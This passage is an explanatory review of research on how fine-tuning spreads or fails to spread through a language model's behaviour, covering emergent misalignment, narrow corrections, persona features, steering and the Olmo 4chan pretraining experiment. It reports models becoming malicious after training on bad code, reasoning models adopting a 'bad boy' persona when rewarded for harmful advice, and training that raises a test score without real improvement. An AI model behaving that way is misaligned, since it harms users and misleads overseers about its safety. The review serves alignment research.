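Evidence from small networks is mixed. In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together ended up side by side when space was limited, as the theory requires. But those networks learned their arrangement from scratch, whereas fine-tuning makes a relatively small change to an existing one. In Masip and colleagues' image network, features mostly faded instead of merging. Their network and training were very different from a language model's, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that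 forgetting can occur without the kind of merging the theory describes.

Even if the theory is right about lost abilities, it doesn't explain emergent misalignment, which depended more on the content of the training examples than on their narrowness. Secure code and correct health advice are as narrow as their harmful counterparts, so training on them should merge features in much the same way. Yet this training didn't make models malicious, and it even repaired models that were.

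### How far a correction spreads

A correction can also change too little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested several ways to improve the behaviour of older Claude models. One was to train a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The trained model almost never misbehaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself, so the training carried over from giving advice to acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

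The most direct method, training on cases that resembled the test, generalised worst. It raised the model's score on that test, but separate audits of the model's behaviour showed no improvement, so anyone relying on the test alone would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Gradient descent may explain why training that looked less relevant did more good. Suppose a model's misbehaviour in the test cases is 3 times a number tied to their distinctive format plus 1 times a number tied to its general character. The smallest change that lowers the total by 1 reduces the first number by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The format accounts for 0.9 of that improvement, so in a situation without the format, the misbehaviour falls by only 0.1. Examples in many formats would spread the changes to format over many numbers, while the changes to character would add up. Kutasov and colleagues'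 results don't establish that this is what happened.

Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from a team's experience of working on the models, not from a controlled experiment, so it doesn't measure how often corrections fail to spread.

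Lindsey's judgement seems to conflict with emergent misalignment, where a few thousand examples of bad code changed a model's behaviour almost everywhere. The difference may depend on whether the model already has a suitable character to strengthen. A villain's habits appear together in many stories, and the helpful assistant is also well established by the time researchers fine-tune the model. This would explain why both the damage and the repair spread so easily in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A developer who wants a combination of traits that is rare in the training text may have to teach it separately in each context. The stories of well-behaved AIs may have helped by giving the model a suitable character to strengthen.

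A correction that generalises poorly changes a behaviour in one context but leaves it unchanged elsewhere. This is inconvenient, but it is evidence against the claim that a behaviour can't be changed without changing other behaviours. A developer may mistake a narrow correction for a broad one, especially if the test resembles the training.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals problems that a test score misses. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rewarded for giving bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or another character, while working out an answer. Such evidence may become rarer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which makes it more important to examine activations directly.

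### Recognising a behaviour and being disposed to it

A model needs to represent malice to summarise a crime novel, identify a threatening letter or refuse to help with fraud. A model that can recognise malice won't necessarily act maliciously. The toxic persona feature is active on quotations from villains in ordinary text, and GPT-4o already had this feature before fine-tuning, when it behaved well. Fine-tuning changed how active the feature became when the model was answering as an assistant.

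The same components may help a model both detect a behaviour and produce it. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text and to steer behaviour. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. If a neuron serves both purposes, deleting it to prevent a behaviour might also make the model worse at detecting that behaviour in others.

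Steering doesn't necessarily preserve the distinction either. Vetter and colleagues added their directions at every token, in both the user's message and the model's answer. If a user pastes in a letter and asks whether it is a threat, subtracting a malice direction throughout could make the letter seem milder to the model than it is. Applying the change only while the model writes its answer might avoid some of this, though the answer still depends on what the model has understood. A test of general knowledge wouldn't detect the problem, so developers would have to ask the steered model to identify threats and manipulation.

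Removing all examples of a bad behaviour from the training data might therefore make the behaviour harder to control. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a message board known for abusive posts. In models trained on more toxic text, the direction representing toxicity overlapped less with the directions of other features. In a toy experiment, a feature also became less entangled with others as it became more common in the data.

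Before correction, the models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic language. But after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate share of 4chan text, around 10%, were less toxic than those trained only on clean text. They also kept more of their general language ability than models made less toxic by other methods.

Less overlap would explain both benefits. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.4 with the direction for blunt criticism. Subtracting 1 unit of toxicity then lowers the reading for blunt criticism by 0.4, so the model also becomes worse at criticising a bad essay plainly. If the overlap falls to 0.1, the same correction lowers that reading by only 0.1, and a developer can steer harder before the loss becomes noticeable.

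Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that developers choose pretraining data more carefully, partly because so many of the documents that activate harmful features are about villains and domination. Removing those documents might weaken the characters that fine-tuning can later strengthen, but it might also leave the model with a less distinct concept of what to avoid. The Olmo experiment supports keeping some of the bad examples, at least for toxic language in a small model when the developer applies a correction afterwards. Without the correction, the added text made the model more toxic.
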